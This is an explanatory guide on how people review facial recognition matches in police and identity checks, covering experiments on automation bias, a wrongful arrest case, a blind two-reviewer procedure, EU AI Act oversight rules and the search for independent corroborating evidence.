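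The verdict swayed volunteers just as much whether they were told it came from a computer or a person, although they were more likely to say they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's. A second officer who knows that a colleague has said "same" is therefore likely to be swayed much as one who knows only the software's answer would be.

### Overruling software that is right

Reviewers also reject correct answers. In five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, summarised by Mueller and colleagues, participants had help from software that was more than 90% accurate, and they knew its exact accuracy. Most did better with the software than without it, but on average, participants using it did far worse than the software alone. They missed its errors and overturned many of its correct decisions. Surprisingly, they did no better when the software's mistakes fell on pairs of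 faces that people find easy, though reviewers should be best placed to catch those errors.

Carragher and Hancock had to add mistakes to the software's answers, since it made none on their photographs. Mueller and colleagues instead showed participants the software's real answers. They recruited people living in London and chose 160 pairs of male faces to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Sixteen of the pairs (10%) showed different people. The software judged every pair correctly, and the researchers told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Participants rated each pair before and after seeing the software's answer. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 was a match, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

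Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody got the perfect score they would have had by copying the software. People who said they trusted AI more were no more likely to follow its advice, and participants had only a weak sense of their own accuracy.

The groups made different kinds of mistakes. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more willing to say that two faces matched, and so missed more of the rare mismatches. Their confidence also changed by about the same amount whether the underlying score was far from the threshold or close to it. Those who saw scores changed their minds less when the score was close to the threshold. Seeing a score therefore seems to help people judge when to trust the software, at least if they know the threshold and the score is informative about the faces.

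The software in this experiment was never wrong, so the results cannot show how often people catch its mistakes. They do show that people overrule good advice even when they know how good it is. This may be partly because people judge resemblance differently from the way the software scores it. Mueller and colleagues asked another 111 people to rate how alike the faces were, and the ratings correlated only moderately with the software's scores (0.54 for matching pairs and 0.43 for mismatched ones).

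### Random scores and criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the details that often accompany the photographs in a police candidate list sway the people reviewing it. They recruited 149 adults online in the United States, and each did two simulated searches. In each search, participants compared a real surveillance image of a suspect with photographs of three candidates, rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, and then chose one as the culprit or answered "none of them". The researchers had found the candidates by searching the internet for lookalikes, so all of them were presumably innocent and "none of them" was always the right answer.

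One search was for an armed robber, and all the faces were of white men. The researchers randomly gave each candidate a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. The other search was for a robber, and all the faces were of Black men. Here the researchers randomly gave each candidate one biographical detail: he had convictions for similar crimes, he was already in prison when the robbery took place, or he had served in the US Coast Guard.

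| | Average similarity rating | Share of those who chose a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The random scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom people accused. The criminal record had a smaller effect on similarity ratings, but participants who picked someone chose the man with the record about twice as often as either of the others. Twenty-two people picked the man who was supposedly in prison during the robbery. Stewart and Kukucka suspect these participants noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the date, so his imprisonment made him seem more suspicious instead of ruling him out.

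The experiment tested only whether a higher score draws accusations towards one candidate and away from another, so it does not show that reviewers resist automation bias when they make the final decision. In the search with scores, 110 of the 149 participants (74%) accused someone, and all 110 were wrong. They may have done so partly because a machine had supposedly picked the candidates, or just as many might have accused someone without it. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody saw the faces without scores. The 110 choices also leave room for a moderate effect of the scores, since the top-scoring candidate's true share of accusations could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 43%.

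The effect on similarity ratings is also uncertain, because the candidate with the score of 98 always appeared first, and his position may have raised his rating. In an earlier study that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers shuffled the results of real fingerprint searches, and examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match.

The experiment also can't establish that a biography influences people more than a score does, because one search used only Black faces and the other only white ones. About 69% of the participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare, which may have made them rely more on the biography. Most participants also failed an attention check. But the candidates did not closely resemble the culprits, and a real database would return closer lookalikes. Stewart and Kukucka think the true biases are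 probably larger.

Choosing reviewers who are good with faces may not prevent them from being swayed by someone else's judgement. Curley and colleagues showed 195 participants short videos of people walking down a corridor, then a face, sometimes with a statement that a super-recogniser had judged it to match or not to match. The statements affected participants' accuracy and confidence, and those with better face memory were no less susceptible. However, only one participant qualified as a super-recogniser, and participants had to remember a face rather than compare two photographs side by side.

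### How much a reviewer's "same person" is worth

Even without any of these influences, a reviewer may be fooled by the same resemblance that fooled the software. Edakoth and colleagues measured how often this happens using false matches from four commercial algorithms. They compared good, passport-style photographs of 2,087 people and sorted the false matches into three bands by how strict a threshold each one would pass:

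- The loosest band covered false match rates from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.
- The middle band covered one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.
- The strictest band covered one in 100,000 to one in a million.

Each of the 801 untrained reviewers judged 12 pairs: three false matches from each band and three pairs that showed the same person. Each reviewer saw pairs from only one algorithm. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest, and recognised only 67% of the true pairs.

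The algorithm made a considerable difference in the strictest band. The published values of *d′* and *c* imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth.

A strict threshold would still reduce the number of false matches that reviewers accept. The false matches that pass it are harder for a person to catch, but there are far fewer of them. In a million comparisons of different people, about 900 would fall in the loosest band, and reviewers would accept about 77 of them. Only about nine would fall in the strictest band, and reviewers would accept about two.

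To see how much a reviewer's "same person" adds to the software's match, an officer can start with the odds that the match is right and multiply them by

$$\frac{\text{share of true pairs the reviewer calls the same}}{\text{share of false matches the reviewer calls the same}}$$

In the loosest band this ratio is 0.67 / 0.085, or about 8. In the strictest it is 0.67 / 0.21, or about 3.

In the invented burglary search, about 83% of candidates at the stricter threshold were the culprit, which is odds of 4.8 to 1. If a reviewer says "same person", the odds rise to about 15 to 1, or 94%. If the culprit had only a 10% chance of being in the gallery, her agreement would raise the probability from 44% to about 72%, so more than a quarter of the candidates she approved would be innocent. At the looser threshold, where about 5% of candidates were the culprit, her agreement would raise the probability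 to only about 15%.

A reviewer's judgment that two photos show different people is also weak evidence. In the strictest band, reviewers made that judgment about 33% of the time for true pairs and 79% of the time for false matches, so it divides the odds that the match is correct by only about 2.4. Police who drop every candidate a reviewer rejects will lose some real suspects.

These multipliers are rough, and several features of the experiment affect them:

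- **Difficulty:** Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest false matches in each band and the lowest-scoring true pairs above the strictest threshold. Reviewers would probably do better on typical pairs.
- **Image quality:** The photographs were sharp and well lit. A still from a shop camera gives a reviewer less to work with.
- **The software's verdict:** The reviewers did not see it. In Howard and colleagues' study, seeing "same" raised acceptance of both true pairs and mismatches, which would have reduced the multiplier from about 3.7 to 2.9.
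- **Gallery size:** Even the looser threshold in the burglary example was at the strict end of the range tested. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse beyond it, so a multiplier of 3 may be too generous.
- **The mix of pairs:** Nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, which may have made reviewers readier to say "different". Mueller and colleagues' participants, who saw nine matches for every mismatch, did better on the matches.

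A second officer also saying "same person" doesn't justify multiplying by 3 again, because people tend to be fooled by the same faces. When Mueller and colleagues compared separate groups of participants, the groups' average ratings of the mismatched pairs correlated at about 0.9. If two people look so alike that the first officer confuses them, the second probably will too, even if she doesn't know what her colleague decided.

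The multipliers also cannot be used for a courier whose selfie has failed a check, because Edakoth and colleagues tested pairs that software had accepted, and the courier's reviewer sees a pair that software has rejected.

### Combining independent judgments

An organisation can record a reviewer's judgment before she sees the software's score and then average the two, instead of giving either the final say. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) investigated when this is more accurate than relying on the better of the two alone, in *Unlocking the power of partnership*.

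They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Suppose a tester takes one pair of photographs of the same person and one pair of different people, both at random. The AUC is the chance that the same-person pair gets the higher similarity rating, counting a tie as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{same}} > s_{\text{different}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{same}} = s_{\text{different}})$$

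On this measure, random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so testers can use it to compare a cautious reviewer with a bold one, or either with software.

The main test used existing ratings of 84 pairs of faces by 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students. The software's accuracy, measured by AUC, was 0.947. Phillips and colleagues put its scores on the same scale as the human ratings and averaged them with each person's ratings. The closer a person's accuracy was to the software's, the more the average improved on the better of the two. People could be somewhat less accurate than the software and still help, probably because they made different mistakes. But when someone's AUC was more than 0.092 below the software's, or under about 0.855, averaging usually made the result worse than the software alone.

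Averaging each person's ratings with the software's gave a mean AUC of 0.962, but 18 of the 73 combinations scored below the software alone, which had an AUC of 0.947. When Phillips and colleagues averaged in only the people within the limit and used the software's ratings alone for everyone else, the mean rose to 0.969 and no result fell below 0.947.

A police force could not adopt 0.092 as its own limit, because Phillips and colleagues chose it to give the best results for these particular people and photographs. In a second test, with 184 people, 20 difficult pairs and different software, the limit was 0.188. The software in the main test dates from 2015, and if a newer product separates a force's images almost perfectly, a reviewer can improve little. Both limits also assume a plain average, and giving weaker reviewers less weight might make their judgments useful.

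An organisation that wants to use this method has to test its reviewers and its software on the same images. Otherwise it cannot know whether a particular reviewer's accuracy is close enough to the software's to help.

### Why review can both help and harm

Edakoth and colleagues found that human review removes most false matches, while Carragher and Hancock found that it makes good software less accurate. These findings can both be true because the first is about false matches alone and the second is about overall accuracy. Reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment rejected 79% of the false matches in the strictest band, but also a third of the true ones. If most of the software's matches are right, reviewers can easily reject more true matches than false ones, which lowers overall accuracy.

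For police, that can still be a good tradeoff, because a lost lead usually does less harm than a wrongful arrest. Overall accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it is a poor measure of whether review protects the public.

For the courier, the danger is that a reviewer will agree with the software when it wrongly labels two images of the same person "different". In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students correctly identified 66% of same-person pairs when the label was "different", compared with 74% when it was "unresolved". A reviewer would still restore many genuine couriers' accounts, but fewer if she knew the software had rejected them.

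People can rely both too much and too little on software in the same session. The students in that experiment accepted 52% of the wrong "same" labels and overruled 30% of the correct "different" ones. Telling reviewers to trust the software less would not necessarily help, because they might overrule it more often when it is right. They need to make a judgment before they know the software's answer, and whether they can depends on how the organisation arranges the review.

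None of these experiments followed real police reviewers through cases where the truth later came out. The participants were mostly volunteers with little at stake. Officers who know that a mistake could put someone in jail may be more careful, but they may also be under pressure to solve the case.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police had searched the national database with a CCTV image of the burglar, and the software had returned Choudhury's photograph, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*. His photograph was in the database only because police had mistakenly arrested him in 2021.

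Thames Valley Police said the arrest was based on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" that Choudhury matched the man in the footage, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*. The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful or that racial profiling had influenced it. It said the technology had provided intelligence but had not determined the arrest.

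Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no beard. He assumed an officer had seen "a brown person with curly hair" and decided to arrest him. His solicitor, Iain Gould, makes a similar criticism in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, and adds that the custody photograph was taken more than four years before the crime. Gould is suing the police on Choudhury's behalf, so his account is not neutral.

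The published accounts do not establish that automation bias caused the mistake. The officers assessed the match after the software had returned Choudhury's photograph, which is the situation in which wrong labels swayed Fysh and Bindemann's students. But a reviewer who didn't know the software's answer might also have accepted the match, as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers did with about a fifth of the false matches in the strictest band. Either way, the officers' opinion was not independent corroboration, and the force was wrong to treat it as a separate basis for the arrest.

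The officers who interviewed Choudhury quickly agreed that he was not the man in the footage, according to Gould. By then he had spent almost ten hours in custody. The police had detained him even though he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, according to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*, a Romanian report of his interview with the Guardian.

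## Arranging a review that does not defer to the machine

A reviewer who knows the software's answer leans towards it, even when somebody has told her to ignore it. The organisation therefore has to control what she sees and when she sees it. For a police candidate list, the review should run in this order:

1. Choose two reviewers who have done well on a hard face-matching test.
2. Have each of them describe the probe image in writing before seeing any candidate.
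3. Remove scores, ranks and biographical details, shuffle the candidates and show them one at a time.
4. Have each reviewer compare every candidate with the probe image feature by feature, and answer "same person", "different people" or "cannot tell".
5. Keep the first reviewer's answers from the second.
6. Record both sets of answers and reasons, including disagreements, before anyone reveals the scores.

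Researchers have tested some of these steps on faces. Others come from fingerprint work or police line-ups, and nobody can be sure how much they help with face searches.

Somebody other than the reviewers has to run the search, because whoever runs it sees the scores and the ranking. A small force with only one trained person could have her run the search and borrow reviewers from a neighbouring force.

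### Choosing reviewers by test

The case for testing reviewers is that, in experiments with faces, individuals differed widely in ability and years in the job helped little. Stewart and Kukucka explain that experience helps only when people learn whether they were right. A police reviewer may never find out what happened to the candidate she picked. Stewart and Kukucka also note that the audit that found few FBI agents had been trained counted nearly 60,000 face searches by untrained users at seven federal agencies.

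An easy test will not identify suitable reviewers. Edakoth and colleagues found that the false matches in their strictest band were harder to tell apart than the pairs in the current Glasgow Face Matching Test. Reviewers' *d′* was 1.24, against 1.64 to 1.75 on the Glasgow test's short forms. Someone who passes the Glasgow test may still accept the lookalikes that software returns.

A force could build a harder test the way Edakoth and colleagues did. It would run photographs through its own software, take the highest-scoring pairs that show different people, and mix them with pairs that show the same person. The force would need photographs of people whose identities are certain, and it may have to move some experienced officers to other work.

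Reviewers who score well can still be biased, so they need the other safeguards too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which misleading information swayed experienced crime scene investigators as much as it swayed undergraduates.

### Describing the probe image first

Suppose a still from a camera shows a dark patch on a man's cheek. A reviewer who has just looked at a candidate with a scar there may take the patch for a scar. If she wrote "dark patch, possibly a shadow" before seeing the candidate, she can still change her mind, but anyone reading the file will see that she did.

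This step comes from linear sequential unmasking, a procedure that gives examiners information in a fixed order. Forensic scientists designed it so that an examiner would document the mark from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. Stewart and Kukucka recommend an expanded version, which Kukucka helped develop. In it, examiners never receive information that is irrelevant to their decision. If relevant information could bias them, they receive it late and in the smallest useful amount, and it is recorded.

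The evidence for describing the probe first is indirect. In an early fingerprint experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. This shows that examiners can read the same mark differently, but the experimenters varied what examiners knew about the case, not when they saw the suspect's print. Stewart and Kukucka did not test the step on faces either. Describing the probe first takes a few minutes per image, though, and may reveal that an image is too poor to search.

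### Hiding records and shuffling the list

The operator can decide what to withhold from the reviewer by asking whether a detail helps someone judge if two images show the same face. The reviewer should have the date of a custody photograph, because faces age, but not a candidate's burglary conviction. A record showing that a candidate was in prison on the night of the crime matters a great deal, but the investigator can check it without telling the reviewer.

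A serious objection to hiding criminal records is that some burglars do reoffend, so a reviewer who takes a record into account might be right more often. Stewart and Kukucka reply that such a reviewer would be right for the wrong reasons, and that others would give her opinion too much weight. A detective who knows about the conviction would unknowingly count it twice, once directly and once through her opinion of the faces. This double counting would occur even if the record is informative, so only the detective should weigh it.

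Experiments with faces support hiding records, but the evidence for shuffling comes from fingerprint searches, where examiners favoured whichever print was at the top of the list. Shuffling also removes useful information, because in the British laboratory test the software nearly always put the right person at the top if he was in the gallery. A reviewer with a shuffled list of 200 faces would have to study all of them, and people are less accurate with longer lists, according to research cited by Stewart and Kukucka. It is better to cut the list to a handful before shuffling it. The investigator can see the original order after the review.

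Showing candidates one at a time is a practice from eyewitness line-ups. It is meant to stop people from choosing whichever face looks most like the culprit when none is a good match.

### Should reviewers see the scores?

Showing reviewers the scores can warn them about a borderline result, as it did for Mueller and colleagues' participants, but scores can also mislead, as random ones did in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

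A real search can resemble either experiment. A high score is useful if the culprit is in the gallery and the image is clear, but it can only mislead if he is absent. The reviewer cannot know which kind of search she has.

Double counting is a problem here too. An investigator who hears that the software gave a man a high score and that a reviewer agreed will probably treat these as two separate pieces of evidence, but they partly overlap if the score helped persuade the reviewer.

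Stewart and Kukucka describe two ways to handle the machine's scores. The more cautious is to hide them from the reviewer altogether. The other is to have the reviewer record her decision before she sees the scores, then let her revise it if she documents the change. They concede that the second method would not necessarily prevent bias, but it would make the influence of bias visible.

For police candidate lists, it is better to delay showing the reviewer the scores until she has given her first answer. Every candidate has already scored high enough to be on the list, so the scores add less than they would in an identity check. The investigator still learns which results were borderline. He should treat the reviewer's first answer as her evidence and any later change as partly due to the software's scores.

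### Comparing feature by feature

People normally take in a face as a whole. Edakoth and colleagues explain that professional examiners train themselves to compare individual features instead of relying on this impression.

The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which writes guidelines for forensic face comparison, recommends a method called morphological analysis. The examiner first studies each image separately and notes what the lighting, angle or blur may have hidden or distorted. She then compares the two faces part by part, including the outline of the face, the brows, eyes, nose, mouth, ears, lines, scars and moles. Next she weighs the similarities and differences. A wide nose in both images is weak evidence of a match because many people have one, while similar scars in the same place are much stronger evidence. One clear difference can outweigh many similarities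 if age, expression, weight or camera angle cannot explain it. Finally, another examiner checks the work.

Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced people became more accurate at comparing faces after being told to concentrate on specific features. Typical training courses have had poor results, but the benefit of training depends on what reviewers learn to do. Reviewers can also notice marks, scars and tattoos that the software may ignore.

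The main drawback of such a review is the time it takes, and Edakoth and colleagues point out that many organisations do not allow enough for a full comparison. They also criticise the FISWG guidelines for concentrating on procedure and treating review as separate from the software. A force could follow the procedure exactly and still not know how many false matches its software and reviewers let through together.

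### "None of these" and "cannot tell"

A reviewer needs to be able to reject the whole list, since the culprit may not be in the gallery. Most participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment had this option and still accused someone, so the two researchers suggest also reminding reviewers that the culprit may be absent, another practice from line-ups.

Reviewers should be able to answer "cannot tell" as well as "none of these", because otherwise a reviewer with a blurred image has to guess. Edakoth and colleagues let their volunteers answer "I am not sure", and counted this as "different people" in their results. Police should likewise not act against anyone on a "cannot tell", but they should not treat it as clearing the suspect either. A nervous reviewer may give this answer every time, so supervisors should ask for a reason, such as "the cap hides both ears".

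### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

Stewart and Kukucka recommend that a qualified colleague check each judgment without knowing the first reviewer's decision, a practice forensic scientists call blind verification. Knowing that decision may sway the colleague, as other people's verdicts swayed the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' study.

The two reviewers should be about equally good. Phillips and colleagues took 73 people who had rated the same faces and averaged the ratings of every possible pair. The more two people differed in ability, the less their average improved on the better person's ratings, and when they differed widely, the average could be worse. The study supports combining independent ratings, but it did not test a rule that both reviewers must say "same person" before police act.

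Edakoth and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what that rule would do. In the strictest band, a reviewer accepted 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones. If two such reviewers made their mistakes independently, both would accept

$$0.21^2 \approx 4\% \text{ of false matches} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.67^2 \approx 45\% \text{ of true ones.}$$

If the two reviewers always made the same mistakes, the second would change nothing and the figures would stay at 21% and 67%. The real figures lie somewhere in between, because some lookalikes fool most people. A second reviewer therefore reduces the risk to innocent people by an uncertain amount, but also causes the police to lose some correct leads.

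Reviewers may discuss a case only after both have recorded their answers, and those original answers should stay in the file. If they disagree, they should not keep talking until one gives way and then report a joint answer.

### Reviewing a list of six faces

In this invented case, a doorbell camera films a man breaking into a house. The operator chooses the sharpest frame from the original recording and sends it, with the frames on either side, to two reviewers, Reid and Osei, who work separately.

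Reid writes that a cap hides the hairline and that only the left ear is visible. The earlobe joins the cheek without a notch, and the nose is wide with a rounded tip. A small dark spot below the left corner of the mouth appears in three frames in a row. Osei's description is similar, but she adds that the spot could be a flaw in the compressed video.

The operator then runs the search, which returns six faces above the threshold of 0.80. She crops out names and case numbers, labels each photograph with a letter from A to F and its date, and shows them to each reviewer in a different random order. She reminds the reviewers that the burglar may not be on the list. The scores in the last column stay hidden until both reviewers have finished.

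| Candidate | Reid | Osei | Main reasons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Different | Different | Earlobe hangs free | 0.86 |
| B | Different | Different | Narrow nose with a pointed tip | 0.84 |
| C | Same | Cannot tell | Earlobe and nose agree; reviewers disagree about the spot | 0.82 |
| D | Different | Different | Earlobe hangs free; thin upper lip | 0.83 |
| E | Different | Different | Strong overall likeness, but the earlobe hangs free | 0.91 |
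| F | Cannot tell | Different | Photograph is 11 years old; Osei finds the nose too short | 0.81 |

When the operator reveals the scores, Osei looks at E again because he scored highest. His photograph shows the ear clearly from much the same angle, so she keeps her answer and notes that she checked. Reid also keeps his answer on C. They write:

> We compared six candidates with the doorbell image without seeing scores, names or records. We both judged that A, B, D and E are not the man in the image. On C, Reid answered "same person" because of the earlobe, the nose and a spot near the mouth. Osei answered "cannot tell" because the earlobe and nose are common shapes and the spot may not be real. On F, Reid answered "cannot tell" and Osei answered "different people". Neither of us changed an answer after seeing the scores. We have not identified the man in the image, who may not be on this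 list.

An investigator could reasonably look for other evidence about C, but he could not tell a judge that two reviewers had identified C. If the spot matters, he can ask for a better copy of the recording. If the stolen goods turn up in E's garage, he should not treat E as cleared, since reviewers often reject true matches.

If Reid and Osei had seen the ranked list together, they might have settled on E because he was at the top, had the highest score and looked most like the burglar. They would have had to notice the ear after forming that impression.

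### Signs that a review is only nominal

A very fast decision is one warning sign, but the threshold for "too fast" should be realistic. Phillips and colleagues used ratings from people who saw each pair of faces for 30 seconds, and most of Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers finished 12 pairs within ten minutes, or under 50 seconds each. A quick judgment can therefore have some value. But a reviewer who clears six candidates in 20 seconds has spent about three seconds on each, too little for a feature-by-feature comparison.

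The file can reveal other problems:

- The description of the probe image is missing, or the reviewer wrote it after the search.
- The second reviewer opened the first one's answer before recording her own, or used the same wording.
- The reasons are general, such as "strong resemblance", and mention no features or differences.
- Nobody has ever answered "none of these" or "cannot tell", although the force often searches poor images.
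- Reviewers have no power to stop a case, or their supervisors overrule them without giving a reason.

Frequent agreement with the software does not by itself show that reviewers are deferring to it, since they may agree often because the threshold is strict and the images are good. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on European law, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can show that two people signed a form, but not whether either would have caught a mistake.

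### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act includes rules on human review of some face-recognition results, but they do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), adopted in July, moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The Act's transitional rules treat older systems differently, so users whose software is already on the market should check those rules too.

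The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly concerns the company that builds a high-risk system. The company must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret and override its results, and remain aware of automation bias. The experiments with wrong labels showed that awareness is a weak safeguard on its own. The Act does not require users to hide scores or shuffle lists.

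Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for "remote biometric identification". The user may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Read literally, this covers questioning a candidate as well as arresting him.

The two reviewers need not be independent of the search. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from one organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system, who has usually seen the scores. The article also does not expressly forbid the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer, although a court might read "separately" as forbidding it. A force that wants blind review has to require more than the Act does.

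The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, because the exception has to come from legislation. But national lawmakers can exempt the users whose mistakes can put someone in jail.

The rule does not cover a courier's selfie check, because Annex III, which lists the high-risk systems, excludes software whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who she claims to be (extract in Statewatch's *Annex I*). Other parts of the Act may still apply to AI at work.

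Some one-to-many searches also fall outside the rule. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) explain that a system is "remote" only if it identifies people without their active involvement. A search for a burglar caught on camera is remote, but a search with a photograph that police take of a suspect in custody is not, because the suspect takes part in the procedure. In the Commission's *Biometrics*, a guide with the same examples, a stadium gate that checks visitors against a list of banned people is also outside the rule, since visitors step in front of the camera. A false match at the gate can still lead to an innocent visitor being turned away, so the legal boundary does not match the risk of error.

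A system can also do both kinds of comparison. Under the draft, a border gate that checks a traveller against her passport is exempt, but it counts as remote identification if it also compares her face with a criminal database. A platform that compared couriers' selfies with a gallery of banned workers might lose its exemption in the same way, although the draft does not discuss that case and is not final.

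Article 26 sets out the duties of users. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must:

- follow the system's instructions and give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk covered by the Act;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
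- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Police have further duties when they search recorded images. They must document each use in the police file and report on their use every year. To run a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect if it rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. According to the Commission's draft, police may compare an image of an unknown attacker with their database without authorisation, but they need authorisation to trace a known suspect's movements through camera footage.

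Article 26 also prohibits police from taking any decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's output, but it does not specify what else they need. The Commission's draft suggests that a reviewer's agreement is not enough, although a force might argue that it is, since her opinion is not part of the output. In the draft's example of a search after a terrorist attack, police must corroborate the ranked candidates with other evidence before they identify anyone.

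## Finding evidence that does not depend on the match

Officers sometimes count it as other evidence when someone else notices the same resemblance. To tell whether evidence is independent, an officer can ask whether it would still point to this person if the resemblance were a coincidence.

Suppose C, the candidate on whom Reid and Osei disagreed, is innocent and happens to look like the burglar in the doorbell film. The same resemblance might lead a third reviewer to say the faces match and a neighbour who saw the burglar leave to pick out C's photograph. But C's fingerprints would not be on the back door, and his phone would not have been in the street at the time unless he had some other reason to be there.

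### Applying the test

The formula for what a reviewer's agreement is worth works for any evidence, with one refinement:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{culprit})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{innocent lookalike})}$$

The chance of finding the evidence if the person is innocent has to be estimated for an innocent lookalike, because the search chose him for his face. Suppose police would find the stolen goods at the home of one culprit in five and one innocent person in 10,000. Finding them then multiplies the odds that he is the culprit by 2,000. Those figures also hold for a lookalike, because resembling the burglar does not make an innocent man more likely to have the stolen goods at home. For evidence that depends on appearance, the chance for an innocent lookalike may be several times the chance for an ordinary innocent person.

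| Evidence | Would it point to an innocent lookalike? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A second face search | Yes, even with another company's software | Nothing that would make it independent |
| An officer's opinion of the photographs | Yes | Nothing that would make it independent |
| A witness's pick from a lineup | Often | Whether the witness named him before the search |
| Clothing | Only if the garment is common | Whether police found the garment itself, or only one like it |
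| Height and build | Often, since many people are of average size | Whether they rule him out |
| Phone location | Only if he was nearby for another reason | How precise the location is, and who had the phone |
| Payment records | Only if someone else used his account | Who had the card or the login |
| Number-plate readers | Only if his car was nearby for another reason | Who was driving |
| An alibi | No, a true one points away from him | Whether a record or a disinterested person supports it |

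A fact can also be worthless as corroboration because of which photographs police searched. If they searched custody photographs, every candidate has been in custody, so C's arrest record adds little. If they searched only local photographs, the fact that he lives nearby adds little.

Officers have often relied on their own opinion of the photographs. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 after a false match. Garvie (2023), writing for defence lawyers, says the detective's only further step was to compare the suspect's photograph with Parks's mugshot. The ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* adds that an officer who had seen the shoplifting suspect thought the result matched his memory. Neither opinion was evidence independent of the match. Parks had been miles away and had an alibi that police could have checked, but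 he spent ten days in jail.

Garvie also describes New York detectives who texted a photograph of the "possible match" to an eyewitness to a sock theft. The witness had only one face to consider and already knew whom the police suspected.

A neighbour who recognises a man in the footage and names him before anyone runs a search is a better witness. A lookalike could fool her too, but people recognise familiar faces well, and nobody has searched millions of photographs for the closest lookalike.

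### Looking first for what would clear the person

Officers should start by looking for facts that would clear the candidate, because weak confirmation is easy to find for almost anyone. A man who lives in the same city as the burglar may well own a dark jacket and have driven down the victim's street that month. A single fact that firmly contradicts the match can end the inquiry into him in an afternoon, before anyone knocks on his door.

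Before contacting a witness, an officer should therefore find out:

- whether the candidate was in prison, in hospital or at work at the time;
- whether his height, build, scars or tattoos rule him out;
- whether what witnesses said about the culprit's habits fits his life;
- whether the culprit left a name, a payment or a telephone number behind.

The last check is especially valuable because it does not start from the candidate. The record of who paid for a meal leads investigators towards the culprit even when his photograph is not in the gallery.

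Height and build are useful mainly for ruling people out, because many people share a given height and build but a large mismatch is hard to explain away. Software that compares cropped faces does not measure height, so height is separate information. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a false match. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. She nevertheless picked him from a photo lineup. Police should have given her description more weight than her lineup choice, because the description came before the face-recognition search and did not depend on it.

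Witnesses can misjudge height, especially if they were frightened or saw someone sitting down. An officer should check the estimate against a door frame or shop counter in the footage before ruling someone out over a difference of an inch or two.

Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when someone in Detroit took a man's car at gunpoint. The victim's description of the woman involved did not mention a pregnancy, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026). The victim later picked Woodruff's photograph, but police had used an old driving-licence picture although a newer one existed. Inquest, a magazine about criminal justice, reports that police arrested her at home about two weeks after the carjacking. An officer who had found out how she looked that month would have had good reason to stop pursuing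 her as a suspect.

The search results can also give users a reason to doubt a match. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that if a gallery holds several photographs of the candidate and only one ranks near the top, the person in the probe image may not be in the gallery. This check still relies on comparing faces, so it cannot corroborate a match.

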